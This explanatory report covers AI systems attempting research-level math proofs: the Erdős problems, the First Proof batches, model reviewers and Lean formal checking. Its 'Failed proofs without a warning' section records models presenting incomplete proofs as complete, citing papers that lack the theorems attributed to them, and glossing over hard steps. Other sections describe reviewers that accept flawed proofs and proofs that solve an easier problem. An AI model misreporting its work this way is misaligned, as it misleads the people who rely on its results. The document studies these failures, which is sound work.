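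Only five of the 13 were new results, and three of those were partial solutions. Aletheia itself found solutions to another five in the literature, and experts later located earlier solutions to the remaining three. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found it harder to search the literature and work out what Erdős meant than to check the proofs. In one case, a solution was correct for the problem as worded in Erdős's own paper, but the wording turned out to be flawed.

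Newer systems have done better, though on different problems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, reports that one of its authors checked ten proofs by GPT-5.5 that a model verifier had accepted, and all ten were correct. With a sample of ten, the true share of accepted proofs that are correct could be as low as 69%. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written four days later, reports that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

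### First Proof and the option to decline

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, so experts can judge the proofs knowing that a solution exists. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in February 2026 in *First Proof*.

Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different base models. For four of the ten problems, neither version submitted anything, either because it reported finding no solution, because it ran out of time or, once, because a final check by Gemini rejected the proof. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, give the experts' verdicts on the other six:

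| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Nine of the 12 proofs were correct, a much better record than on the Erdős problems. Aletheia's headline score of six out of ten counts the better version for each problem, which the researchers chose using their own expertise. A user with only one version would have had four or five correct proofs out of six.

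Gemini's final check caught none of the three failures. It marked two as correct and rated the false proof of problem 7 as fixable, but the revised version was still false. That proof relies on the claim that a space's Euler characteristic, a certain count of its holes, must be even if the space has a particular kind of symmetry. This holds only for spaces that meet a finiteness condition, which the proof never establishes.

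OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. For some of them, its researchers had picked the best of several attempts, and they had used ChatGPT to help verify the proofs, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five were likely correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because Aletheia gave no answer to some problems, it left readers with fewer false proofs to check for a similar number of correct ones.

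For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no submission 0, a proof with probability $p$ of being correct scores $2p - 1$ on average, so submitting it raises the expected score only when $p$ is above 50%. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right. Siege's submitted proofs were correct less often than Astra's (60% against 70%) even though it declined half the problems, but the two use different models and the samples are small.

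### Failed proofs without a warning

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how proofs fail. In June 2026, about 30 referees graded 39 submissions from four systems. Seventeen passed with at most minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

The editors' summaries mention only five of the 22 failures in which the model admitted that its proof was incomplete, and in one of these it then continued as if the proof were complete. There may have been more such admissions, since the summaries did not record them systematically. The summaries mention no admissions in the five failures of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose prompt told it not to return until it had a complete proof. In one of those five, the model cited a paper for a theorem matching the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

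How polished a proof looked was also a poor predictor of whether it was correct. Referees found that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

Two systems also failed in the same way on Problem 3, which is to determine for which probabilities an inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system that runs on the same model both based their proofs on a comparison lemma and an estimate of tail probabilities, which they attributed to papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to UCLA's version of the lemma. A user who compared the two proofs would have seen matching strategies and citations, but neither proof was valid.

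### Model reviewers

In ProofCouncil, the system with the best results in the second batch, one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes the proof and another criticizes it over many rounds. Because a critic that has followed every draft may become too lenient, a fresh copy must also accept the final version. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) compares the model reviewers' verdicts with the referees'.

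On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted drafts at seven points, and fresh critics rejected every one. The referees agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete. On problem 8, however, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. On problem 3, the referees found a proof correct up to minor revisions, but the critic rejected it at every stage.

The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the failed proof of problem 8 again. Given only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After it was given the human solution, it recommended major ones. It agreed with high confidence that the central claim had no proof only after it was given the referees' reports. A user working on a truly open problem has neither a human solution nor referees' reports to give the model.

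ProofCouncil did well on 30 open problems supplied by working mathematicians. Of the 21 results that reviewers assessed, five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. No reviewer found a false proof among those that claimed to solve the stated problem. But two proofs solved an easier version of the question, which a critic that reads the problem the same way as the author is unlikely to notice.

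A high pass rate from model reviewers is weak evidence of correctness unless an expert also checks the solutions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. Each stronger model tried the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and a new copy of the model that proposed each one reviewed it. The reviewers accepted 84%, including all 17 from the last and strongest model, even though it had the hardest problems. No expert checked the solutions. Some counterexamples were as simple as a graph with a single vertex, which the conjecture was surely not meant to cover.

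Reviewers can also reject a false proof for a bad reason. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test of whether a GPT-5.4 reviewer could find the fatal step in Aletheia's false proof of problem 7. Without guidance, such a reviewer is easily distracted by a harmless convention about the groups involved, or by later errors, and misses that step. The researchers shortened the proof and spelled out the convention before the test.

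Asking model reviewers how sure they are may not help. For *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a paper in probability theory, one model edited the proofs and a model from another family then re-read them. All 58 of the second model's reports stated high confidence, and none gave a confidence figure for an individual proof. The researchers went through the reports and found that the reasoning held up for 226 proofs and was only partial for 14, but they could not have identified those 14 from the stated confidence.

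Using reviewers from different companies is an obvious remedy, but its benefit may be limited, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. None of these studies measured how often reviewers from different companies accept the same false proof.

Human reviewers sometimes disagree too. The seven experts who disagreed about Aletheia's proof of problem 8 found no errors in it, but they had different views on how much detail a publishable proof needs.

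### Formal proof in place of confidence

Some systems search for proofs directly in Lean, so false proofs never reach the user. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that one such agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Experts had to separate 63 correct proofs from 137 flawed ones for Aletheia, but this agent's proofs didn't need that sorting. However, systems that work in Lean have fewer existing results to draw on, because Lean's library contains only a tiny part of the mathematical literature.

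The alternative is to find a proof in ordinary language and translate it afterwards. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that did this for all seven main theorems in two papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. One of the problems, number 1051, was among the two that Aletheia had been the first to solve fully.

Formal checking can settle in days whether a claimed proof of a famous problem is correct, while referees might need months. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, it took less than 48 hours to check a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis posted by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude.

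Someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem. The AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, when the wording on the website was vague and, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.
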